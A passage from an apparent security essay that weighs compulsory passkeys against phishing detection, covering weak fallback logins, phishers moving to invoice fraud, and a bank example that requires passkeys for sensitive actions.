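The strongest objection is that enrolled accounts can still be phished if they keep a weaker login as a fallback, because the phisher chooses what the fake page asks for. If an account accepts either a passkey or a password with a text code, the fake page will ask for the password and the code. Enrolment may still help a little, since someone who always logs in with a fingerprint may find a password request odd or may have forgotten the password. But raising enrolment from 36% to 70% while keeping every fallback might barely reduce the number of accounts that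 phishers can steal.

A more uncertain objection is that phishers would switch to other methods. Companies can stop device-code phishing with one setting, so it is a poor long-term alternative for phishers. No setting stops an employee from believing a false invoice, and AI has made it easier to write one for each target. Some phishers would therefore turn to scams like this if stolen logins became scarce. They would probably not recover everything they had lost, because they would have to overcome the victim's doubts and often get a second employee's approval, while a stolen login can be used or sold without the victim's further involvement. The best test would be to compare total fraud losses before and after a large service made passkeys compulsory, but no study has done this yet.

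Required passkeys therefore seem to protect the accounts that have them better than detection does, and the Cloudflare attack is the clearest example. Across the web as a whole, browser warnings probably still protect more people from fake logins in 2026, because they reach nearly everyone and few services have removed their weaker login methods. A service can benefit from passkeys before it removes those methods entirely. Northmoor Bank could keep passwords for checking a balance, but require a passkey from customers who have one before they pay someone new, change a phone number or add another passkey. A phisher with a stolen password could then see the account but would find it much harder to empty it or keep control of it.
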